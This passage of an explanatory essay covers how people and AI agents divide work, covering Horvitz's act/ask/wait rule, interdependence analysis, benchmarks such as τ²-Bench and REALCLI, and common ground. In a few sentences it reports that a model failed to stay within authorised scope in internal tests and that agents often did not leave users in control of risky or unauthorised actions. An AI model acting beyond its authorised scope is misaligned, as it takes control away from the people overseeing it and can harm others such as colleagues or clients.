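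The committee expects AI to be most useful, and least likely to leave people unprepared, when it helps them understand a situation. People are most likely to lose track of what is happening when a system completes a whole function, from gathering data to carrying out the action. Intermediate levels of automation left people better informed than full automation did, but generally not by enough to solve the problem. If Paul hasn't looked at the sales data since Monday, he may well approve a wrong total on Friday.

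### The dispute over levels

Johnson and colleagues think levels of autonomy are a poor basis for designing joint work, partly because "autonomy" has two meanings. A machine can be *self-sufficient*, meaning it needs no outside help, or *self-directed*, meaning it is free from outside control. Someone who asks for a system with "medium autonomy" could mean either. An agent that can do every part of a job but starts only when told to is fully self-sufficient but not at all self-directed.

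The answer also depends on how one defines the task, because almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is small enough. Entries in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US government competition for driverless vehicles, had to navigate a course on their own, but none could have gone to a shop and bought groceries.

Sheridan and Verplank's scale described a single decisive step, as the title of their table made clear, but later researchers applied it to whole jobs, where several things happen at once. Johnson and colleagues show why this is difficult with their adaptation of level 6, in which the computer tells the person what it will do early enough for the person to stop it. The person must therefore watch while the computer works, but the table includes no function for stopping it.

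More broadly, they object that levels describe the computer and leave out what people need from it. Automating one part of a job changes the rest of the job for everybody, and a designer can't work out those changes from a number between 1 and 10.

Human-factors researchers David Kaber and Mica Endsley defended levels of automation in separate replies in 2018. According to the National Academies report, they argue that levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and let researchers test systematically how automation affects awareness, workload and performance. They also point out that levels needn't be fixed, and that designers have to decide how to share control whatever they call it.

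In a response to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning nonetheless agree with him that research should move away from constrained, artificial situations and towards the problems of real operating environments. They also credit him with the view that existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Levels of automation may therefore be more useful for comparing conditions in an experiment than for predicting what will happen in a control room or an office.

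A single level of autonomy for an agent working on the folder would hide the main decisions, because each kind of action can have its own level. A sensible agent might read files freely, edit drafts and report each change, and email clients only with approval.

If the level of automation can change during the work, either the system or the person can set it. Researchers call the first *adaptive* automation and the second *adaptable* automation. A 2021 review by Gloria Calhoun, which the National Academies committee cites, found that studies comparing the two generally favoured adaptable automation for workload, performance and user preference, though there were few such studies. The drawback is that people may be too busy to change the setting when they most need to, as Paul probably would be an hour before the deadline.

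Recent schemes for language-model agents also describe the person's part. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* names its five levels after the user's role, from operator, who directs the work, through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, who only watches. This partly answers Johnson and colleagues' complaint, because a designer can see from each level's name what the person has to do. But the scheme still gives no role to Ines, who made no request.

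### A rule for acting, asking and waiting

An agent can use decision theory to choose among these levels. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz applied it in the late 1990s to LookOut, a Microsoft Research system that helped people schedule meetings. When somebody opened an email, LookOut estimated how likely they were to want their calendar. It could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment, which the person could correct and save. The estimates came from a text classifier initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar.

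Horvitz assigns a value to each combination of what the system does and what the person wants, and chooses the option with the highest expected value. A simpler version needs four quantities:

- p is the probability that the person wants the action.
- B is the benefit if the agent acts and the person wanted it.
- H is the harm if the agent acts and the person didn't want it.
- c is the cost of asking.

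Let waiting be worth 0, and suppose that a person who is asked always answers correctly and at once. The agent then acts only if the answer is yes, so asking gives the benefit with probability p and never causes the harm:

- Act: pB − (1 − p)H
- Ask: pB − c
- Wait: 0

Asking is better than acting when the expected harm from an unwanted action, (1 − p)H, is greater than the burden of a question, c. Asking is better than waiting when the expected benefit from a wanted action, pB, is greater than c.

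Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure what Paul wants, with B = 5 and c = 1. The units are arbitrary.

| | Emailing the client (H = 100) | Replacing a table that only Paul uses (H = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = **−5.5** | 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = **4.0** |
| Ask | 0.9 × 5 − 1 = **3.5** | 0.9 × 5 − 1 = **3.5** |
| Wait | **0** | **0** |

The agent should ask about the email but replace the table without asking, even though it is equally sure of what Paul wants in both cases. At this level of confidence, the answer changes when H reaches 10.

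One can also hold the harm fixed and vary p. For the email, the agent should wait if p is below 0.2, ask if p is between 0.2 and 0.99, and act only if p is above 0.99. For the table, it can stop asking once p reaches 0.8. Horvitz derives two such thresholds in general form, and LookOut let users set them directly.

Asking isn't always a good compromise. If the penalty for asking were 3, the agent should never ask about the table. It should replace the table if p is above 0.5 and otherwise leave it alone.

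The values also change with the situation. According to Horvitz, an unwanted action does more harm when the person is concentrating on something else. LookOut therefore gave people time to read a message before offering help, and waited longer after long messages. When it couldn't work out the day and time of a meeting, it showed the relevant week instead of guessing, following Horvitz's principle that a system should do less, but do it correctly, when it is unsure.

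The same principle applies to the email. The agent can write it without asking and leave it in the drafts folder, and Paul can decide whether to send it. An unwanted draft does about as much harm as an unwanted table. Splitting a step this way is often better than either doing all of it or asking about all of it.

### What the rule leaves out

*Delay.* The rule assumes an immediate answer. If Paul is out for an hour and the benefit of the email falls from 5 to 1 in that time, asking is worth 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1, slightly less than doing nothing. The agent still shouldn't send the email without asking, since that is worth much less than zero.

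Asking Paul nine separate questions about nine tables may disrupt his work more than nine times as much as asking one, because each question interrupts the same afternoon. Mirsky and colleagues warn that repeated requests for approval can burden people, and that too many make an assistant less useful. The agent could ask one question about all nine tables, which would take less of Paul's time, but he may look less closely at each table.

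*Inattentive approval.* The rule also assumes that Paul always stops an action he doesn't want. Suppose he stops only a share q of them. Asking is then worth

pB − (1 − p)(1 − q)H − c.

For the email, with q = 0.5, this comes to 4.5 − 5 − 1 = −1.5, so asking a careless approver is worse than sending nothing. Paul would have to catch more than 65 per cent of the unwanted emails for asking to be better than sending nothing. The average manager in Wiles and colleagues' "tool" group fell well short of that. This suggests that designers shouldn't assume q is close to 1, although searching whole documents for mistakes is a different task from answering a yes-or-no request.

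How often people click "approve" is an unreliable measure of their attention. If 90 of the agent's 100 requests are for things Paul wants, he will approve 90 even if he reads every word. If he is careless, he might approve all 100. The difference shows up only in the other 10 requests, so it helps to check those, for example by planting a few that he ought to reject. It would also help to record whether he opened the email before approving it and how long he spent on it.

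Even an attentive person may be unable to judge a request. Mirsky and colleagues point out that handing someone a decision does little good if they lack the context, time or expertise to make it. For example, "Replace table 3?" is a poor question for Paul if he can't see what will change or who else is using the table.

The agent has to estimate p, and it may be far too confident. If it puts p at 0.995 when the true value is 0.9, it will send the email under the rule, with an expected result of −5.5. The more harm an action can do, the smaller the error in p that can lead the agent to act when it shouldn't. The rule depends on the agent's ability to tell its correct judgements from its incorrect ones, which Mirsky and colleagues distinguish from the confidence a system expresses.

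*Other people.* On Thursday, Paul did want the new table, so p was 1. Under the rule, the agent then has no reason to ask, because the rule counts only the harm of doing something Paul doesn't want. The harm to Ines needs its own term. If X is the expected harm to others, acting is worth pB − (1 − p)H − X. Asking Paul reduces X only if he knows that Ines is using the table. Otherwise the agent has to ask Ines, or at least tell her.

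The agent should first rule out the actions it has no permission to take, and only then compare the rest, because permission can't be weighed against an action's benefits. Suppose that only a partner in the firm may send reports to clients. Paul isn't a partner, so he can't authorise the agent to send a report, however much he wants to send it and however useful it would be. If the agent needs permission, it has to ask somebody who can give it.

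People rarely state the limits when they delegate a task. Mirsky and colleagues note that a person may authorise an agent to gather information while expecting to keep control of the important decisions. They want people to be able to limit an agent's resources, tools and scope without listing every permitted action. They add that gaining more autonomy does not replace the need to respect those limits.

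Military researchers have tried doing this with "Playbook" control, which the National Academies report describes. A person chooses from preset patterns of behaviour and can restrict them further. For the folder, an "update the figures" play might allow the agent to change numbers in tables that nobody else has open, but not to edit the prose or send anything. Paul could then make the request in three words and still know what he had authorised.

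An agent also has to keep to its limits, and stronger models don't automatically do so. The Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

*REALCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of behaviour in agents that work by typing commands to a computer. Its benchmark has 101 tasks, each in two versions. In one, the agent gets complete instructions and works alone. In the other, a scripted user supplies the instructions bit by bit, corrects them, and decides whether to authorise actions with serious consequences. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to bundle up sensitive files as if this were routine, and the agent has to recognise the possible leak.

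Liu and colleagues tested 33 combinations of models and the software that runs them. Taking part in the work didn't reliably help users get a better result, as overall success rates were about the same whether or not they took part. The agents did fairly well at making their plans and progress clear and at recovering from failures. They did worse at letting the user redirect them, being accurate about risks and limits, and leaving the user in control of risky or unauthorised actions. The best combination scored about 50 per cent on average (the paper gives both 49.2 and 52.7).

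Strict scoring partly explains the low scores for collaboration. An agent passes a scenario in a task only if it satisfies every item on a checklist, and it gets credit for the scenario only if it passes in at least 75 per cent of the tasks where the scenario comes up. An agent that asks permission correctly in seven tasks out of ten therefore gets no credit. This is harsh as a measure of average behaviour, but reasonable for actions such as deleting files, where three failures in ten would be far too many.

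### When only the person can act

So far the agent has been able to do the work itself, but often it can't. A customer whose phone has no signal may have to switch off airplane mode themselves. A customer-service agent can only tell them to do it, but it is still responsible for getting the phone to work.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on tasks where the user can also act. In its telecom tasks, the agent can read and change the customer's account, and a language model playing the user can read and change settings on a simulated phone. Each can see only its own side, and they take turns. For example, the agent might enable roaming on the account and then ask the user to toggle mobile data. The benchmark counts a task as solved if the phone and the account end up in the right state.

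Barres and colleagues ran each of 114 tasks four times. Averaged over the four runs, GPT-4.1 solved 34 per cent of the tasks, o4-mini 42 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49 per cent. GPT-4.1 did much better in two domains where only the agent could use tools, solving 74 per cent of tasks in online retail and 56 per cent in airline bookings.

To find out how much of the difficulty came from working through another person, they also tested the agent with direct control of the phone. When it had to guide the user instead, the success rate was 18 percentage points lower for GPT-4.1 and 25 points lower for o4-mini. Part of this gap comes from a difference in information, because the agent working alone also received a ticket that summarised the problem and explained what would count as solving it, while the agent guiding the user had to get this information from the user.

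In another version, the agent received the exact sequence of steps and only had to work with the user to carry them out. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini both did better than with no plan, and o4-mini gained more. In the ordinary version, success was close to zero on tasks that required more than seven actions. The agents did not do much better alone on such tasks, so communication can't have been the only problem.

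Barres and colleagues checked 50 telecom conversations by hand and found that the simulated user made errors in 16 per cent, including 6 per cent where the error made the task impossible. In retail, the figures were 40 and 12 per cent. They attribute the lower telecom rates to the phone, because a simulated user that can check the phone's actual state has less to invent.

Newer models have largely overcome the difficulty that these tasks measure. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5, which it released in April 2026, scored 98.0 per cent on the telecom tasks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, says leading models now routinely score above 80 per cent in all three of these domains. The scores may not be strictly comparable with those of 2025, because Sierra has since corrected many of the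 tasks. GPT-5.5 solved only 37.4 per cent of the tasks in a newer domain, but that domain tests a different ability, finding the relevant information in a collection of documents.

A score of 98 per cent is good evidence that a model can talk a cooperative person through a repair. But the benchmark's users are designed to cooperate, using the phone only when the agent asks and not trying to solve the problem themselves. A real customer might restart the phone while the agent was still changing the account, or say that airplane mode was off without checking. Agents also tended to do better with a simulated office administrator who was comfortable with phones than with a simulated retired librarian who knew little about them, though Barres and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't properly capture the gap between an expert and a novice.

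## How should the work be divided between people and the agent?

In the phone repairs, there was no choice about who handled the phone, because only the customer could touch it. But Paul, Ines and the agent can all find data, edit tables and rewrite sentences in the shared folder, so somebody has to decide who does which part. It isn't enough to follow the obvious rule of giving each part to whoever does it better. Engineers have used versions of that rule for decades, and critics have explained its shortcomings for almost as long.

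### Fitts's list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that included a list comparing people with the machines of the time. The list became a standard starting point for *function allocation*, the engineering term for deciding which jobs go to people and which to machines.

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Noticing faint lights and sounds | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
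| Recognising patterns | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Remembering a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Using judgement | |

Engineers later nicknamed the list "MABA-MABA", for "men are better at, machines are better at". Some of the list is out of date, since software now stores and retrieves far more than anyone can remember. But updating it wouldn't solve its main problems.

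One problem is a lack of data. Jamieson and Skraaning note that Fitts and his colleagues saw the need for a research programme to measure how well people and machines perform. Nearly 35 years later, an engineer named Price found that allocation methods still needed large amounts of performance data fitted to the conditions of each new design, and that designers rarely had it. Getting this data is even harder with language-model agents. If Paul's firm spent three months comparing him with the agent, a new model would probably replace the agent before the results were ready.

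Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued in "MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?" (2002) that better data wouldn't help much. The list treats people and machines as interchangeable, as if a machine could take over one task without changing anything else. Researchers call this assumption the *substitution myth*. When Paul hands the tables to the agent, he no longer types numbers, but he has to write the request, check the result and find the sentences that quote the old figures. Ines has to check whether the table she is using has changed.

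In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people. The rest usually includes watching the system and taking over when it fails. People are bad at watching a process in which almost nothing happens, and they lose the skills for taking over if they never use them. They also have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job is hardest. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

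The same could happen in an office. Suppose the agent calculates the totals correctly for six months and then uses the wrong exchange rate. Ines is supposed to catch such errors, but she hasn't worked out a total herself since the spring.

Fitts's list is still good advice for clear cases, such as having the agent add up 4,000 rows instead of asking Paul to do it by hand. It is much less useful for tasks that people and the agent can both do fairly well, and there are many such tasks when the agent runs on a language model.

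### Required and opportunistic interdependence

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) proposes starting from what the parties need from each other. It defines a party's *capacity* for an activity as the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources needed to do it competently alone, and distinguishes two kinds of interdependence.

Interdependence is *required* when the performer lacks some of that capacity. If the sales data are in a system the agent can't open, Paul has to export them. Interdependence is *opportunistic* when the performer could manage alone but would do the work faster or more reliably with help. Paul could update the tables without talking to Ines, but she might mention that the finance department corrected the March data yesterday.

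Function allocation can accommodate required interdependence, since somebody has to fill the gap. It tends to miss opportunistic interdependence because there is no gap to fill. Yet Johnson and colleagues suggest that handling the opportunistic kind well often distinguishes great teams from good ones, though this is their impression from observing teams, not a measured result.

### An interdependence analysis, step by step

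Johnson and colleagues turn these ideas into a table that designers fill in before building anything:

1. Break the job into subtasks.
2. For each subtask, write down the capacities it requires, such as seeing something, knowing something or making a decision.
3. List the possible arrangements. In each, one party performs the subtask and the others may support it. Repeat this with a different performer.
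4. Give each party a colour for its capacity to perform or support.
5. Choose which arrangements to make possible, and work out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct.

The colours mean different things for performers and supporters:

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Can make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not always reliably | Can make it more reliable |
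| Orange | Can do some of it, but not enough | Has to help for it to succeed |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

Here is a short version for Paul's request to update the figures. The ratings are illustrative.

| Subtask | Agent performs | People support the agent | Paul performs | Others support Paul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the final sales file | Yellow: may pick an old draft | Yellow: Paul knows which file is final | Green | Green: the agent searches faster |
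| Calculate the totals | Green | Red | Yellow: makes occasional slips | Yellow: the agent checks his sums |
| Replace the table without disrupting anyone | Orange: can't tell who is using the old one | Orange: Ines has to say when she is done with it | Orange: can't tell either | Orange: Ines has to say when she is done with it |
| Correct the sentences that quote the table | Yellow: may change Paul's meaning | Yellow: Paul checks the wording | Yellow: may miss a sentence | Yellow: the agent lists every sentence with an old figure |

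The agent should calculate the totals under both the simple rule and the analysis, but the two lead to different conclusions about the other three subtasks.

If the agent searches for the final sales file and Paul confirms it, the result is just as reliable as if Paul did the whole search, and it takes him ten seconds instead of ten minutes. The simple rule would assign him the whole search because he is the more reliable judge of which file is final.

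The agent replaces tables faster than Paul does, so the simple rule would assign it that job too, as happened on Thursday. This went wrong because the agent and Paul, who are both rated orange as performers, lack the same piece of knowledge. Either of them would need Ines's help, so it makes no difference which one performs the subtask.

Paul and the agent make different mistakes with the sentences. The agent rarely misses a sentence but sometimes spoils one, and Paul does the opposite. Giving the whole job to the better of the two would mean accepting one kind of mistake. Paul could avoid most of both kinds by working from the agent's list.

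The last step turns a chosen arrangement into requirements. For replacing the table, they might be:

- **Observe:** the agent can see that Ines is using the table, and Ines can see that a replacement is waiting.
- **Predict:** Ines can count on the agent not to replace the table before she answers, and the agent has some idea when that will be.
- **Direct:** Ines can postpone the replacement, even though Paul asked for it.

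Each remedy can create a new dependency. The agent now has to wait for Ines, so if she goes home early, Paul doesn't get his table. Somebody else needs the authority to release the table and needs to know why it was held. Johnson and colleagues therefore repeat the analysis after each change to the design.

They acknowledge that their method is weak here because it doesn't directly account for the time and effort that coordination takes. It assigns a colour to an opportunity to help whether the help would save an hour or a minute. If Ines had to answer a question about every table in the folder, she could easily lose more than the quarter of an hour she lost because of the agent on Thursday.

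### What happened when the method met a robot

Johnson and colleagues used the method for their entry in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a software competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Teams remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot in three tasks: walking over difficult ground, connecting a hose to a tap and turning a valve, and driving a car along a road with obstacles. Each team attempted five versions of each task, without knowing the details beforehand, and had 30 minutes per attempt. DARPA delayed communication by at least half a second and limited bandwidth to encourage teams to make their robots more autonomous. Johnson's team accepted a penalty for using more bandwidth to keep the operator involved.

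After analysing the hose task, the team divided the work differently for each subtask. The operator recognised the hose, which is easy for a person, so the team didn't spend time building software for it. The robot had to keep its own balance, because the delay meant the operator couldn't help. The operator and the robot could each position the robot's hand, but neither could do it reliably, so the team made both options available.

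The team also tried to automate grasping and lifting the hose by recording a successful sequence and playing it back. This often failed because the robot couldn't detect whether it had a good grip, and the operator no longer had a chance to check. Playing the sequence one step at a time let the operator anticipate a bad grip, but the only way to fix it was to stop and record a new sequence. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

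The team used about ten of these sequences in each of the five hose attempts, and half ran without intervention. On average, the operator paused nine times per attempt to check something and made seven corrections. Eight of the 50 sequences still failed, but the team recovered each time.

The operator gave 99 per cent of arm commands by dragging a virtual copy of the arm into position, but the team had also kept single-joint control and says it would have failed three of the five attempts without it. Someone dividing the work by average performance would probably have removed that option.

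The team won with 52 of 60 points in a field of 26, ahead of teams with 39 and 34. This wasn't a controlled test of coactive design, because the teams had different software, operators and engineers, and none entered the same system built without the method. Johnson and colleagues are also reporting on their own team's win. Their record of what the operator did is better evidence than the ranking, because it shows which kinds of support people used and what went wrong before they had them. They concede, though, that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without the method.

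### Handovers, swaps and failures

A division of work that is good at the start of a job may not stay good. Adaptive automation can change the division during the work. *Human automation interaction research* (2013) says the purpose of this is to manage workload and improve performance. Johnson and colleagues see knowing what to adjust and when as the main difficulty.

In one example from the driving task, the car left the road on a sharp turn and had to reverse to avoid a building. The automatic method for shifting into reverse failed because the jolt had moved the robot out of position. The operator could see what was wrong and put the car into reverse another way. This worked because the operator had both the information to understand the failure and another means of acting.

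*Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022) offers a way to describe a job without fixing who does each part. It represents each activity as a *joint activity graph* with five elements:

(J, s, I, O, B)

J is the set of smaller activities that make up the activity. I and O are its inputs and outputs, and B records which output feeds which input. The function s combines the results of the smaller activities. For updating a table, s could be a minimum, so that the whole is only as good as its worst part. For example, correct totals don't help if the sentences around them are wrong. If either of two data sources would do, s could be a maximum.

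The graph deliberately leaves out the team, and a separate program decides during the job who takes part and who does what. If the agent can't open the sales system, the missing output shows which later steps are blocked, and anyone with the capacity to get the data can take over. *Interdependence design principles in practice* demonstrates this with teams of unmanned aerial and ground vehicles that play capture the flag and respond to changes in the situation or the team. But a person who takes over a task also needs time to find out what has already happened.

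This time can decide whether a handover is worth attempting. It has to satisfy

t(notice) + t(catch up) + t(do) ≤ t(left).

Suppose the report is due at 5 p.m. and the agent stops at 3.30 with three tables unfinished. Paul sees its message at 4.00. He spends 40 minutes working out which tables are done and where the data are, then 45 minutes finishing the tables, so the report is 25 minutes late. If the agent had left a note listing the three tables and their sources, he might have caught up in ten minutes and finished at 4.55. Writing that note is part of the agent's job, even though it adds nothing to the report.

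Paul and the agent may also swap roles. For example, Paul might take over the tables because the client has asked for an unusual layout, while the agent checks his numbers. If only one of them knows about the swap, they may both edit the tables, or both check tables that nobody is editing. So when one sends "please take over table 4", the other needs to accept before the swap takes effect. *Interdependence design principles in practice* identifies information that teammates depend on here, including who is working on what, what they have started and finished, and how it turned out.

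The interdependence analysis can help the team choose a substitute before anything fails. Anyone rated green or yellow as a performer can take over the subtask, and anyone rated orange can do so with help. If every other party is rated red, the job stops when the performer fails. The team might accept that for formatting the cover page, but probably not for calculating the totals on the day of the deadline.

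### Roles in the 2026 guidelines

Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams*, offer 24 guidelines for teams that include language-model agents. None of them assigns a kind of task to people or agents in the way that Fitts's list did. They mainly specify who is responsible for making the team work, and they address four parties:

- **The agent** should, among other things, keep its communication straightforward and focused on action.
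- **The person working with it** shares context, coordinates with it and checks its output.
- **The team designer** does roughly what a manager does in a human team, and builds agents in modules so that the team's structure can change.
- **The organisation** trains people to use AI and periodically audits the teams.

Other guidelines recommend breaking the task down together, sharing the initiative when tasks depend on each other, and correcting agents that stray from the team's goals.

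Paul and Ines's team has no designer. Paul gave the agent its role in one sentence on Thursday afternoon, and nobody had decided in advance what it could do with a table that two people were using. Under the guidelines, someone would be responsible for deciding that, though in a small office that person might still be Paul.

Yurrita and colleagues began with a workshop for 15 experts on human-AI teaming and related fields. The experts watched a video of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that carries out tasks on websites, and were asked to turn general design guidelines into requirements for a similar agent that was better at teamwork. They thought the guidelines should treat people and agents separately because the relationship between them is unequal. They wanted a person to be in control overall but expected control to shift during the work, which would require proper handovers. One expert would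 "definitely want" an agent that doesn't modify the user's files. This rule would have saved Ines a quarter of an hour, but it would also have prevented the agent from doing what Paul asked.

The researchers then searched the ACM Digital Library, a database of computing research, and selected 93 of the 241 papers they found. They extracted 481 design recommendations, many of them overlapping, and combined them with the experts' ideas into 27 guidelines. Ten other experts used these to suggest ways of preventing a failure in one of four scenarios. Five answered a survey, and five thought aloud as they worked. The researchers discarded one survey response because its quality dropped partway through. They merged overlapping guidelines, which left 24, and reassigned one from the person working with the agent to the team designer because experts thought it was too demanding for lay people.

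The experts found the guidelines more relevant to the coding and legal scenarios than to the travel and health assistant scenarios. One asked who the team was supposed to be when a customer books a trip. The guidelines therefore seem better suited to workplaces, as in the shared folder example, than to consumer services.

It is harder to say whether the guidelines improve anyone's work. Experts judged whether they were clear and relevant, but no one compared the results of a team that followed them with those of a team that didn't. Few studies of teams with language-model agents existed, so the researchers also searched for studies of people working with language models more generally. Some of the advice may therefore come from studies of systems that only answered questions.

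### Efficient work and work worth doing

The most efficient division may leave people with a bad job. The National Research Council's *Emerging Needs and Opportunities for Human Factors Research* (1995) describes how factory owners designed assembly-line jobs around uninterrupted production. Workers had a few repetitive tasks that required little knowledge or discretion. The approach met the owners' own goals fairly well.

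Something similar could happen in an office. If the agent drafts every table and paragraph, Paul may spend his afternoons approving them. The firm would get more reports, but with less practice writing them, Paul would also become worse at judging the agent's drafts.

An interdependence analysis doesn't prevent this, because its ratings describe what people can do at the time the designer fills in the table. Ines might be rated green for calculating totals today, but only yellow after the agent has calculated them all for a year. Designers would need to update the ratings and ask which of them their own division of work is likely to lower.

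One remedy is to give people some of the work that the agent does better. Suppose Ines calculates one table a month herself, which takes her half an hour longer than letting the agent do it. That adds up to six hours a year. Leaving aside whether she enjoys the work, the practice is worthwhile if it saves the firm more than six hours' worth of trouble each year, for instance because she notices one serious error before the client does.

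People disagree about how much of the work they want to keep. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and then surveyed 1,534 about 75 qualities of a good co-worker. About half rated the qualities for a human colleague, and the rest rated them for an AI. Respondents could call a quality "detrimental" as well as unimportant, so the survey could separate people who objected to an AI having it from people who didn't care. They disagreed about whether an AI should take initiative or own outcomes.

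Several people interviewed were happy for an AI to contribute to a decision but didn't want it to have the authority to make one. One valued trying five approaches with AI instead of choosing one in advance, but added, "I wouldn't want it to make any decision on its own for me." Another praised a tool for getting very quickly to about 95 per cent of the result, and didn't want it to do the rest. A third said that the job used to be producing content, and that choosing what to hold back is what matters now.

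These are stated preferences from a survey at one technology company. About 11 per cent of the employees invited responded, and more than two-thirds of those who rated an AI used AI several times a day. People who use it less may want to keep more of their work, or may not have thought about it yet. The questions were also about what an AI co-worker should be like, not which tasks people would hand over, so the answers are better evidence about who should make decisions than about who should update the tables.

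The disagreement is a reason to give people a say in how their own work is divided. Paul may be glad to hand all his tables to the agent, while Ines may want to keep hers because working out the totals is how she notices that a number looks wrong.

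## What must people and the agent know about the task and about each other?

Paul, Ines and the agent each have to know something about what the others are doing, however they divide the tables. On Thursday the agent didn't know that Ines was using the old table, and Ines didn't know that Paul had asked for a new one.

They lacked a *shared task model*, meaning compatible understandings of the goal, the steps, the current state and who does what. These are different kinds of knowledge, which people acquire in different ways and which go out of date at different speeds.

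### Four kinds of knowledge

| Knowledge of | Example from the folder | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| The task | The summary quotes the table, so both have to change together | The agent changes the table and leaves old figures in the summary |
| The partner | Ines recalculates every total before she uses it | The agent gives her a rough draft, and she spends an hour checking numbers that will change anyway |
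| The current state | Ines has the old table open | The agent replaces the table while she is using it |
| Who knows what | The finance department knows whether the March data are final | The agent asks Paul, who guesses |

Psychologists use the term *transactive memory*, from Daniel Wegner's work in the 1980s, for a team's knowledge of who knows what. A team with a good transactive memory can use far more knowledge than any one member has, because each member knows whom to ask.

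A written briefing can teach the agent about the task, and most of it will still be true next month. But the current state may change within a minute, so the agent can't rely on a briefing for that and needs notifications, or has to check again just before it acts.

Long projects may also require more than shared facts. Carroll, Rosson and colleagues (2005) argue that people doing realistically complex work share activities, not just concepts, so their account of awareness includes common ground, a community's practices, the social ties between its members and the way people develop. An agent could know every file in the folder but not that the client hates late changes, which anyone who worked on last year's report would remember.

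### Compatible, not identical

Ines and the agent need compatible understandings of the points where one's work depends on the other's. They don't need to know details such as how the agent queries the sales system or how Ines structures an argument. Suppose Ines believes that the table will stay as it is until three o'clock, while the agent believes that it has to replace the table by three o'clock. Each plan is sensible, but they conflict when the agent replaces the table at half past two and Ines is still relying on the old one.

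Compatible models can still be wrong. If Paul and the agent both mistake an old draft for the final sales file, they will work together smoothly and produce a bad report. Ines could help if she knew the file was an old draft and said so. But *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) cites earlier research that found groups discuss information everybody has more readily than information only one member has.

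### Building, checking and repairing common ground

Common ground is the understanding that the parties share and can count on each other to share. Klein and colleagues treat it as a process of testing, updating and repairing this understanding. In their main example, a senior anaesthetist returns during an operation, sees on the monitors that the patient's heart is beating too fast, and says so. The resident replies that this is better than too slow. The senior anaesthetist can work out from this reply that the heart rate had dropped and that the resident's treatment had pushed it up a little too far, though an outsider would learn almost nothing from it.

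The psychologist Herbert Clark divides common ground into what the parties bring to an activity, what has happened in it so far, and its present state. An agent can have one part and lack another. For example, an agent that starts each session without a record of the last one may know the firm's style guide but not know that a colleague yesterday rejected the change it is about to propose.

How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm a misunderstanding would do. A nod is enough in casual conversation, but people negotiating a contract want stronger evidence that they mean the same thing. In the folder, the agent can choose a column width without confirming it, but before it emails the client, it should state which version it will send and to whom. If it says "I'll send Thursday's draft to the client" instead of "Understood", Paul can notice that he meant Friday's.

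When an agent finds that it has made a mistake, it has to correct the mistake and tell the people it works with. If it discovers that it used an old sales file, it has to correct the table, tell Paul which file it had assumed was final, and warn Ines, who may already have copied two of the numbers. Without the warning, she might keep relying on the old numbers after the table is corrected.

Mirsky and colleagues warn that a language model can give a plausible account of someone's intentions without keeping a consistent model of those intentions or updating it on new evidence. They suggest keeping an explicit record of what the agent believes about each person, along with the evidence for each belief and the agent's confidence in it. People could then check the record and find, for instance, that it still lists Ines as on holiday.

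Common ground is harder to apply as a concept than these examples suggest. *Reconsidering Common Ground* describes difficulties in using Clark's theory to analyse a recorded fragment of abdominal surgery. People can attribute any misunderstanding to missing common ground, so a useful diagnosis has to name the belief that differed and the action that depended on it.

### Working out what somebody wants

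People don't state most of their goals, so an agent has to infer some of them from what people do. Researchers call this *goal recognition*. In one approach, *inverse planning*, the agent considers which goals would explain the actions it has seen. The calculation usually follows Bayes' rule:

P(g | a₁, …, aₜ) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(aₜ | sₜ, g)

After a person has taken t actions, the probability that their goal is g is proportional to its initial probability multiplied by the probability of each action aᵢ in situation sᵢ if g were their goal.

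Suppose Ines opens the April sales file. The agent thinks she is equally likely to be rewriting her analysis or checking one number. She then copies a whole column, which she would do with probability 0.6 if she were rewriting and 0.1 if she were checking. The probability that she is rewriting rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.05), or about 86 per cent. But 0.6 and 0.1 come from the agent's model of how Ines works. If she always copies whole columns, even to check one number, the agent learns nothing about her task from seeing her do it.

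An *assistance game* builds this uncertainty into the choice of action. The person and the assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the goal, written θ. Both try to maximise

J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ],

where π_H and π_R are the person's and the assistant's ways of choosing actions, R is the reward at each step, and γ makes later rewards count a little less. The assistant can base its actions only on what has happened so far. Since its reward depends on the person's real goal and not on their approval, it gains nothing by looking helpful, and it has a reason to watch, wait or ask when it is unsure.

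### AssistanceZero in Minecraft

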